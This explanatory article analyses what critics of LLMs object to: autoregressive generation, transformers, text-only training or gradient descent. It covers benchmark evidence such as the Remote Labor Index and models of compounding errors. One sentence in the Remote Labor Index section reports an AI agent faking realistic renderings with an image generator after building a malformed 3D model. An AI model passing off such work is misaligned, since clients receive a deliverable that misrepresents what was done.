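# What critics of today's AI are criticising: autoregressive language models, transformers, text training or gradient-trained networks

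## What exactly is being criticised?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Many of the people who build them expect this work to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Other researchers expect it to fall short of AGI, but they do not all object to the same thing, and it is often unclear from a single quoted sentence what a critic is objecting to.

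Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who won the Turing Award in 2018, is probably the best-known critic. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs can not approach human-level intelligence". Autoregressive models produce their output one piece at a time, each piece depending on the ones before it, so LeCun was criticising how they generate output. In an interview covered by the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he criticised the training data, claiming that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, has a broader target. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet lists several failings of current models, including trouble with novel problems, and calls them "inherent to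 curve fitting, the paradigm of deep learning". Nearly every modern neural network learns by curve fitting, whatever it learns from and whatever it outputs. This includes the systems that LeCun wants to build in place of LLMs, so Chollet's objection, if right, would apply to them too.

Many of the statements that circulate are less precise about their target. LeCun called it "complete BS" to count on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The remark doesn't specify which part of an LLM is the problem, although the rest of the talk, on learning from images, video and audio, suggests it is the data. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), a summary of a newspaper interview, describes the target more broadly as "large language models and similar approaches". In a 2025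 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun claimed that "just scaling up LLMs" will not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. A supporter of LLMs who thinks they need new training methods could agree with that.

Llion Jones, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind most LLMs), criticises where research effort goes. In VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he worries that researchers keep making small changes to one architecture while "there might be a breakthrough just around the corner". This view is compatible with transformers reaching general intelligence, though the headline suggests otherwise.

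### How a standard language model is made

To sort these claims one has to know what goes into a language model.

A program called a tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary, and it works with these vectors from then on.

The model's job is to assign probabilities to texts. There are far too many possible texts to list, so it uses a rule of probability theory that breaks the probability of a whole text into a product. As Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, set it out, for a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ:

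p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as an opening word, "cat" 0.02 after "the", and "sat" 0.3 after "the cat", then "the cat sat" has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0006. The equation is exact for any distribution over texts, so writing the probability this way assumes nothing about language. It also holds for any other fixed order, such as right to left.

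A model that can supply these factors can also generate text. It computes the probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* stresses that the function is the same at every step and that no separate state of mind persists between steps. Anything the network computes about the cat therefore comes from the text so far.

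In most current LLMs the network that computes the probabilities is a transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give a compact definition. The input is a list of vectors, one per token, with information about each token's position added in. The network has a fixed number of layers, and every layer takes in the list and returns a list of the same length. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. Each position i computes three vectors from its own: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query of position i and the key of position j give a score,

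sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). Position i then receives the average of the value vectors under those weights, multiplied by one more learned matrix. With two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the weights come to about 0.88 and 0.12, so nearly all the information comes from the position that matched. After attention, a small network transforms each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vectors it started with.

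In a transformer that generates text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the model would have access to the token it is supposed to predict. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last position's vector after the last layer.

Before training, the numbers in all these matrices (the weights) are random and the output is nonsense. The model is trained on text that people wrote. LeCun's figures for the amount of text have grown with the field, from about 10 trillion tokens in the 2024 slides to a typical 20 trillion in the interview that IT之家 covered, where he put nearly all the text publicly available on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion. At each position in this text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that really comes next, and the error is −log p. The error is about 1.20 if the true token gets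 a probability of 0.3, and about 0.51 if it gets 0.6. Researchers call this next-token training, or teacher forcing, because during training the model always sees the true preceding text and never its own output. When it later writes, it has to continue text that it partly wrote itself.

Gradient descent is the method that lowers the error. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight went up a little. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

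θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the average error on a batch of text, and η for the size of the step. After a very large number of these steps, the developers stop and the weights stay as they are. This is what Chollet means by curve fitting. The network is a curve with adjustable parameters (1 billion to 500 billion in the models LeCun described in 2024), and gradient descent adjusts them to bring the curve closer to the data. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers. This changes what counts as error, but the training still proceeds by small downhill steps.

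When people use the model, it can also produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it writes before its answer and reads back as input. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern LLMs work this way, and that transformers which do so can provably compute more than transformers which answer at once. Roughly, this is because a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of consecutive steps per token, and a model that first writes a thousand tokens goes through its layers a thousand more times.

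### Four levels of criticism

Critics target four of these ingredients, and each defines a level, meaning the class of systems that a critique is about. A critique of autoregressive generation applies to every model that produces a sequence one token at a time, whatever its architecture and whatever the tokens represent. A critique of the transformer applies to every model with that architecture, regardless of its generation order or training data. A critique of text-only training applies to systems trained only on text. The broadest critique applies to every gradient-trained network, including image classifiers and most robot controllers as well as LLMs. Even that leaves out part of AI, because, as Deep Learning with Python's *What is deep learning?* points out, the field also includes approaches that involve no learning, such as early chess programs built from handwritten rules.

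LeCun's phrase "Auto-Regressive LLM" covers three of the four levels at once. The slide that defines it lists output of one text token after another, a transformer architecture, and training on trillions of tokens. The arguments in the lecture then go after different parts of the bundle:

- If each token has a chance e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. This concerns generating token by token, and would apply to a model of any architecture that does so.
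- These models have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output". This comes from the fixed number of layers. A network with the same layers that filled in a whole sentence in one pass would have the same limit.
- "Most human and animal knowledge is non verbal." This is about the data. Changing the order of generation would do nothing to meet it.

Someone could accept one of these criticisms and reject the other two. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows LeCun presenting the error formula again in September 2025, now with the assumption that errors are independent written out. He still presents it together with the comparison between a child's visual data and an LLM's text, with both arguments under one name.

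Even criticism of "autoregressive" models can have two different targets, next-token training and token-by-token generation, which usually go together. The writer of a comment quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* separates them. The writer agrees that a language model drifts away from sensible text once it has made a mistake, but says the problem "is not coming from the autoregressive part", and instead blames learning purely by imitation, from text in which nobody makes the model's mistakes and then recovers from them. On this view, changing the training could solve the problem even if the model still generated one token at a time.

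LeCun's criticism does not extend to gradient-trained networks in general. In an interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he defended learning by prediction and said that "if we can do video, we can do everything". The JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) design in the 2024 slides is itself a neural network trained to reduce an error. It predicts an abstract representation of missing or future input instead of the input itself.

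Chollet's chapter criticises gradient-trained networks, the widest level, but only those that stay static once training has ended. Chollet treats systems that search or learn while they work on a problem as a break with the "classic deep learning paradigm", and counts chain of thought as a way of searching. So Chollet credits an LLM that reasons at length before it answers with something that a plain network lacks, even though the LLM is still a gradient-trained network.

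### Why the levels are only roughly nested

In practice, people train every large transformer by gradient descent, so large transformers all fall within the class of gradient-trained networks. The other levels do not nest this way. A program that counts how often each word follows each pair of words in a library, and then writes by drawing from those counts, is autoregressive and uses only text, yet it contains no neural network and does not use gradient descent. BERT, an earlier language model, is a transformer that learned from text by filling in blanks, and it was not built to write from left to right. Tokens need not be text either, and LeCun's slides mention image patches and speech segments.

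Generation order, architecture, data and learning rule are better thought of as four separate settings. Six kinds of system show how they vary.

| System | One token at a time | Transformer | Text-only training | Gradient-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style text model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Masked diffusion language model | no | usually | yes | yes |
| Mamba language model | yes | no | yes | yes |
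| Model trained on images and text | usually | usually | no | yes |
| JEPA for video (V-JEPA 2) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Program synthesis (DreamCoder) | no | no | no | in part |

A masked diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several passes. Mamba replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size, which it updates at each token. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract that Language Log reproduces.

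Program synthesis differs most from the rest. Deep Learning with Python contrasts it with machine learning: the model is code instead of an adjustable curve, discrete search replaces gradient descent, and a couple of examples can be enough. DreamCoder searches for short programs that solve given tasks and saves reusable pieces in a library. Its entry in the last column is "in part" because it also trains a neural network to guide the search.

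Some of the "yes" and "no" entries simplify differences of degree. Bertolani and colleagues describe block diffusion models, which produce blocks of tokens from left to right but fill in the tokens within each block together, so they are autoregressive between blocks but not within them. Three of the five larger diffusion models in their comparison began from the weights of an autoregressive model. Success by one of those three is weak evidence that a model could have learned the same things without next-token training. JEPA also works step by step when it plans, even though it produces no tokens, because LeCun's design repeatedly applies the same predictor to its own last prediction.

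Outsiders often cannot fill in such a table with confidence for the strongest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their leading systems. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token, and gave no further details of the architecture, size or training data. Kolaitis and Sengupta class GPT, Claude and Gemini as transformers that generate autoregressively, but this leaves open whether every layer uses ordinary attention, how much of the training used something other than text, and how much searching and checking happens around the model before it answers. When one of these systems solves a hard problem or fails at an easy one, outsiders may be unable to tell which ingredient was responsible.

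Open models allow cleaner tests, but at a much smaller scale. Bertolani and colleagues compare small models trained under identical conditions, so differences between them come from the method rather than the data or training budget. The diffusion models have about 200 million parameters and were trained on 9 billion tokens, roughly 1/2,000 of the amount LeCun cites for a typical LLM today.

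## When does a success or a failure count against a critique?

A critique of AI has three parts: the class of systems it covers, the task those systems supposedly cannot do, and the strength of the claim. In "no transformer can run a company", the class is transformers, the task is running a company, and the strength is "cannot at all". Someone who changes one of these parts halfway through an argument is discussing a different claim.

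A class of systems includes every system of its kind that anyone could build. One transformer that does a task therefore refutes the claim that no transformer can. Establishing that claim by testing alone is much harder, because most possible transformers do not exist yet.

### When one class lies inside another

Let A be a class of systems and B a wider class that contains it. Transformers can serve as A and gradient-trained networks as B. A critic could make either of two claims about a task X:

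- Narrow claim: no system in A can do X.
- Wide claim: no system in B can do X.

The wide claim implies the narrow one, because every system in A is also in B. The narrow claim does not imply the wide one, because B has members outside A. A Mamba language model, for instance, is gradient-trained but is not a transformer. This settles what each possible result means:

- If a transformer does X, both claims are false.
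- If a Mamba model does X, the wide claim is false and the narrow claim may still be true.
- If a transformer fails at X, both claims may be true, but the failure establishes neither.
- If a program with handwritten rules does X, both claims may still be true, because the program belongs to neither class.

It also follows that the wide claim can never be more probable than the narrow one. Chollet objects to curve fitting in general, so he is more likely to be wrong than someone who makes the same objection only to transformers.

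A transformer's failure at a task is some evidence that no transformer can do it, but it doesn't show whether the limit is specific to transformers. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 to "no gradient-trained network can do X", 0.2 to "no transformer can, but some other gradient-trained network could", and 0.6 to "some transformer could". A new transformer then fails at X. Under the first two hypotheses, the failure was certain. Under the third, suppose it had a 50% chance. The total probability of failure was then 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and Bayes' rule gives new probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. The third hypothesis is now less probable, but the first two are still equally probable and would remain so after a thousand more transformers failed. Telling them apart requires testing a gradient-trained network that is not a transformer.

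### Two ways to slide between claims

A critic can switch from a wide claim to a narrow one. Suppose the critic predicts that no gradient-trained network will ever do X, and then a Mamba model does it. The critic replies that transformers still cannot do X, so the warning was correct. Transformers may be unable to do X, but the prediction was about all gradient-trained networks, and it was wrong. Narrowing a claim in response to evidence is honest as long as the critic presents the change as a correction.

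A defender can make the matching mistake by answering a narrow claim with a success from outside the class it covers. Suppose a critic claims that a model trained only on text cannot judge whether a stack of boxes will fall over, and the defender points to a model that judges this well but was trained on images as well as text. That success is not evidence against the claim. The critic might even cite it as a sign that the images helped, but it would be weak support unless somebody had also tested a comparable model without images.

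Both slides are easy to make by accident. People use "LLM" both for models trained only on text and for models that take in pictures, so two people can argue for some time before noticing that they mean different systems.

### Three strengths of claim

"Cannot at all" is the strongest claim, and a single success refutes it, whatever the success cost.

The claim that a type of system "cannot do X at a feasible cost" needs a stated budget before anyone can test it. A system that does X for ten million dollars refutes the claim that such systems cannot do X at all, but leaves open whether one could do it for a hundred dollars. A cost claim also needs a date, because prices change.

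"Will not be what gets there" is a forecast about which approach will first reach some goal, usually AGI. It follows from either of the stronger claims, that no transformer can reach AGI or that none can at a cost anyone would pay. But it can be true even if both are false. If a Mamba model reached AGI a year before a transformer did, the forecast about transformers would have been correct, even though a transformer could reach AGI. Partial successes can make such a forecast less probable, but they cannot refute it.

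A critic can therefore retreat by weakening the claim as well as by narrowing the class of systems it covers. Someone who said "cannot" in 2024 and says "will not be what gets there" in 2026 has made a weaker claim, and evidence against the old claim may not count against the new one.

### Claims that something must be added

Many critics say that a kind of system needs something more, such as a long-term memory, a search procedure or a program that checks its answers. They claim that a system A cannot do a task X without an addition M, so the class they are criticising is A without M. Only a system in that class doing X would refute the claim. If somebody builds A with M and it does X, that is what the critic expected.

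The combined system's success also doesn't prove the critic right, because A might have managed without M. The direct test is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without M. However, the success does refute the claim that no system containing A could do X.

A claim that a method will not be enough without some addition becomes untestable when the critic does not name the addition. Any new system differs from the last one in some way, so the critic can always credit its success to that difference. LeCun's remark that "just scaling up LLMs" will not be enough has this weakness. Developers seldom make a model larger while keeping everything else the same, so a newer model's success rarely tests his claim.

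### A worked example: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work can be done by AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The benchmark has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, most of them from freelancers' past work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

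In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced a new model on November 9, 2026, and the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's rate as 41.3%, or 99 projects if the company ran all 240.

What this refutes depends on what kind of system Fable 5.2 is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, describes that model as a large language model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Fable 5.2 accepts images as well as text, so it is not a clear example of a text-only system.

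| Claim about the 240 projects | Does the 41.3% refute it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient-trained network can complete a quarter of them | yes | Fable 5.2 is a gradient-trained network |
| No agent that runs on an LLM can complete a quarter | yes | Fable 5.2 is an LLM |
| No model trained only on text can complete a quarter | no | Fable 5.2 also takes images |
| An LLM needs software tools to complete a quarter | no | agents use tools on this benchmark |
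| No agent that runs on an LLM can complete half | no | 41.3% is less than half |
| LLMs will not be what leads to AGI | no | completing these projects is not AGI |

Mazeika and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the AI systems of the time were far from able to do this work on their own. The rise does not refute that conclusion, which was about the agents that existed then and is still true of them. Anyone who took 2.5% as a limit on LLMs was generalising from the failures of six agents to a whole class.

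In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the gain on this index "alone establishes" that the model can handle previously impossible tasks. The results support this if "impossible" means that the 2025 agents could not do them. Mazeika and colleagues tested seven setups, counting GPT-5 twice because they ran it with two sets of tools. The seven had 27 successes in total, some of which may have been on the same project. So at least 72 of the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed were ones that every 2025 setup had failed. But those projects were never impossible for LLMs as a class, since an LLM has now completed them.

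#### What the scores leave open about cost and additions

A high automation rate does not by itself refute a claim about cost. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8%, or 38 projects, for the earlier model Fable 5, with a budget of up to $150 per project. Half the projects had cost $200 or more when a person did them, so any success on those within the budget was cheaper than the professional. But all 38 successes could have come from the cheaper half, where some professionals charged less than $150. Refuting "no LLM agent can do a tenth of these projects for less than a person charges" would require the costs for each project. Mazeika and colleagues use these costs to calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the total bill for all 240 projects falls if the buyer always takes the cheapest acceptable version. The cost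 comparison can also change quickly. For example, Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1.

The Center for AI Safety also changed several things at once. It gave its agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The center found that this reviewer improved results. Whether the 15.8% counts against a critic therefore depends largely on what exactly the critic said was missing. If a critic said in 2025 that LLM agents would need something to check their work, the 15.8% does not refute the claim, because these agents had a checker. If the critic meant that the checker would have to be something other than an LLM, the result does count against the claim, since the reviewer was itself an AI agent and presumably ran on an LLM.

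Only one comparison in the 2025 results tests the same model in two setups. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. That is four projects against two, too few to say much about the tools, but it shows that a score measures a model together with its setup.

#### Why the remaining failures do not identify a cause

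Fable 5.2 still failed at 58.7% of the projects, about 141. Critics could blame token-by-token generation or gradient descent, depending on which they object to. The score is equally consistent with either explanation, and with the agent having had poor tools or run out of time.

More detailed descriptions of the failures are of limited help because they don't establish what caused them. In 2025 the evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, with some deliverables in more than one category. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to explaining the failures by noting that many agents could not check their own work, especially when this meant looking at or listening to it. But an agent might check a 3D model badly because it learned too little from images, or because it could not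 operate the 3D software.

One of the Center for AI Safety's examples has the same problem. Asked to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it from a 3D model, GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to fake the picture. Someone who thinks LLMs lack a world model, a learned model of how situations change, would expect this failure. So would someone who thinks the training rewarded work that merely looks right, and that different rewards would fix this in the same network.

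The center also found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. This is weak evidence against the argument that errors pile up over a long output, because the hours a person worked are a poor guide to how many tokens an agent has to write. A project that takes a person many hours may need little text from an agent, and the agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

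Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI can do a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team. The claim that no LLM can hold down a remote job is therefore about a harder task, and the 41.3% score does not refute it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. This is evidence about those six models on those tasks. Like the 2.5% score, it does not set a limit for LLMs in general.

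To find which ingredient is at fault, researchers would have to compare agents that differ in only one way, as Bertolani and colleagues did with small models. The agents with published scores here all run on LLMs and differ from one another in many ways.

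## Do errors pile up when a model writes one token after another?

In LeCun's formula, an answer of n tokens has probability (1 − e)ⁿ of being correct, where e is the chance that any one token takes it outside the set of correct answers. With e = 0.01, a 200-token answer is correct with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. The probability drops below one half at 69 tokens, or at about 690 if e is 0.001. On the slides that PPC Land describes, LeCun adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

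Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. The argument doesn't need the first two. Let eₜ be the probability that token t ruins the answer, given that no earlier token has. The chance that an answer of n tokens succeeds is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), which still shrinks exponentially as n grows if every eₜ stays above a fixed positive number.

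A token ruins an answer only if the model does not correct the error later. If a model writes a wrong sum and fixes it two lines later, the error did not ruin the answer. So a defender of autoregressive models has to show either that tokens that ruin the answer become rarer as it goes on, or that they are so rare from the start that the decay hardly matters at useful lengths.

### Unequal and dependent errors

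Most tokens are easy. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate out the key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, such as a factual claim or a logical step. Grammar and the nearby words largely determine the others. If k of the n tokens are key tokens with error rate e, and the others have a much lower error rate f, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e)ᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

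If an answer has 10,000 tokens and only 50 key tokens can be wrong, each with a 1% error rate, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If every token had a 1% error rate, the chance would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If even one in 10,000 easy tokens goes wrong, the 61% falls to 22%. The result also depends on how the number of key tokens grows with the length of the answer. The table extends the example to a million tokens, again with no errors on the easy ones.

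| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 1,000,000 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| in proportion to length | 5,000 | practically zero |
| with the square root of length | 500 | 0.7% |
| with the logarithm of length | 75 | 47% |
| not at all beyond 50 | 50 | 61% |

If key tokens are a constant share of the text, the decay is still exponential, only slower. The measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite puts that share at about 9% of natural text, so a 10,000-token answer would have 900 key tokens and a success rate of about 0.01%. They hypothesise that the share is smaller in longer answers, partly because one method discards 99% of the context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result suggests a model can often work from a short summary of the earlier text, but it doesn't show that a longer answer contains no more decisions to get wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues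 acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

They also argue that uniform compounding is incompatible with the gains from majority voting. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. But such a gain is compatible with uniform compounding, because if 40% of the solutions are right and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the right answer is still the most common.

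A model can also do better than the independence assumption predicts if its errors are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose it makes no errors on half its tasks and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it gets 51% of 200-token answers right, compared with 13% if errors were independent and equally likely on every token. Some agents are uneven in this way. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely got out. The paper calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

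Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this with an error rate of q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹ at step t, where q is the error rate when the preceding text has no errors and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise that rate. With q = 0.1% and c = 0.01, the rate at step 200 would be about 0.7%. These values are illustrative, since the paper does not fit the model to data. If c is well above zero in practice, LeCun's formula overestimates the chance that an answer is correct.

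### What recovery changes

The simplest model of recovery has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an answer that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track gets back with probability r. The probability of being on track after n steps is

Pₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0 this is LeCun's formula. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the probability of being in a correct state levels off at about 91%, however long the answer gets. The model will almost certainly have made mistakes along the way, so this helps only when the final state is what matters, as with a program that has to run or a proof that has to be valid.

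Some mistakes are final, such as deleting the only copy of a file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore adds a third state, failure, which an agent never leaves. In its example, an error enters with probability 0.03 per step, and an uncorrected error turns into failure with probability 0.05 per step. These probabilities imply that the long-run chance of failing at each step is about 3% with no recovery, 0.9% if the agent recovers from an error with probability 0.1 per step, and 0.15% if it recovers with probability 0.9. A run that starts without errors lasts about 53 steps on average with no recovery and about 650 with a recovery probability of 0.9, but survival still declines exponentially, as in LeCun's formula with a smaller e.

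*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which the agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Miranda proposes plotting success against length for a model that works with a strict checker, to test whether the recovery model fits the curve better than (1 − e)ⁿ.

### Experiments with long chains of steps

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because adding disks makes it longer without making each move harder. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

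In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that write a chain of thought. Accuracy fell to zero on all four once the puzzles were large enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) almost every time. With ten disks (1,023 moves), its first mistake often came around move 100. In a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, it went wrong after about four. So the model's error rate varies with the puzzle. Even within Hanoi, a constant rate fits poorly. A first mistake around move 100 suggests an error rate of roughly 1% per move, but at that rate the model would fail about 27% of the five-disk puzzles, which it almost always solved.

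Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the full list of moves for the largest Hanoi puzzles would not fit within the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. But the output limit does not explain the failures at ten disks, because the 1,023 moves fit easily. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models solved large river crossings when a solution existed, but still had trouble with Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

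*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then told them at every turn which words to look up and add to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn got worse over many turns. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. More mistakes in the record led to more new ones, even in larger models. Models that wrote a chain of thought at each turn did not show this effect. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. A chain of thought is itself produced one token at a time, so these results are hard to reconcile with the view that token-by-token generation causes errors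 to pile up.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got a single move wrong about 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an unaided run has a 50% chance of making an error within about 350 moves. The system called the model afresh for each move, giving it the current position and the strategy but not the earlier moves. It sampled several answers, discarded malformed or overlong ones, and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other.

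If the samples are independent and, in the worst case, wrong answers always agree, a wrong move wins such a vote with probability 1/(1 + 499³), or about 8 in a billion. The chance of a perfect run over a million moves is then 99%, compared with about 1.5% if the winner needed a lead of only two votes. A few extra samples per step can therefore make up for a very large increase in the number of steps, even if nothing checks whether a move is right. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

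### Papers from 2026 that defend a collapse

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, gives the most explicit recent theorem. It bounds the decision advantage, which is the probability that the right conclusion holds minus the probability that it doesn't, given the model's internal state. The theorem covers reasoning along a single path, with some noise at every step and no backtracking, resets or outside signals that remove the noise. Liao also assumes that each step multiplies the difference between correct and incorrect runs by at most a constant η < 1. After L steps, the advantage is then at most ηᴸ times its starting value. With η = 0.99, an advantage of 0.9 falls below 0.1 after about 219 steps.

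The exponential decay follows almost directly from the assumption about η, which Liao does not derive from how language models work. There is some reason to doubt this assumption, because a transformer that has written "x = 7" can attend to the same text, unchanged, a thousand tokens later.

Liao's tests with real models don't settle the matter either. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o navigated a text-based game, and agents with periodic resets explored more and went back and forth less. But the experiment reused a stored answer whenever the same room and options came up again, so an agent could walk in circles without any build-up of noise. The agents with resets also had a rule against repeating moves within a phase, which may explain part of their advantage.

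Other papers derive decay from different assumptions. In the model of *Planning with Transformers* (2026), accumulating context raises the error rate until the right token and one rival are equally likely to be chosen, and the chance of recovery has a fixed upper limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if each step errs with probability at most ε, the chance of at least one error in n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, with equality for independent errors and no self-correction. LeCun's formula is therefore the worst case for a given error rate. The paper also proves that decay is exponential on some problems, but this does not show that such problems are typical. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a limit from how much the input reveals about the right output. This limit applies to every kind of generator, so switching away from token-by-token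 writing would not remove it.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, claim that an autoregressive model cannot take back an early error, and they propose a system that lets it do so. The system writes in segments, measures how uncertain the model was about each, and erases and rewrites the most uncertain ones. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters this way. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller model's average accuracy was 43.3%, against 38.2% for the best competing training method, and the larger model's was 44.8%, against 41.4%. Both models still write one token at a time, so the problem Wang and colleagues call a curse is the lack of a way to delete text, which they could add without changing how the model generates it.

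### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

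One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so this is close to the case that LeCun's formula describes. For even odds of getting 17 million lines right without any repair, the error rate per line could be at most

ln 2 / 17,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸

or about 4 in 100 million. At one error per thousand lines, the chance of success would be around e⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. The test is less extreme if one counts only the lines the proof needed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also covers a shortened version of 76,000 lines, for which even odds require an error rate of about 9 in a million. That is still far below the error rates in the Hanoi experiments.

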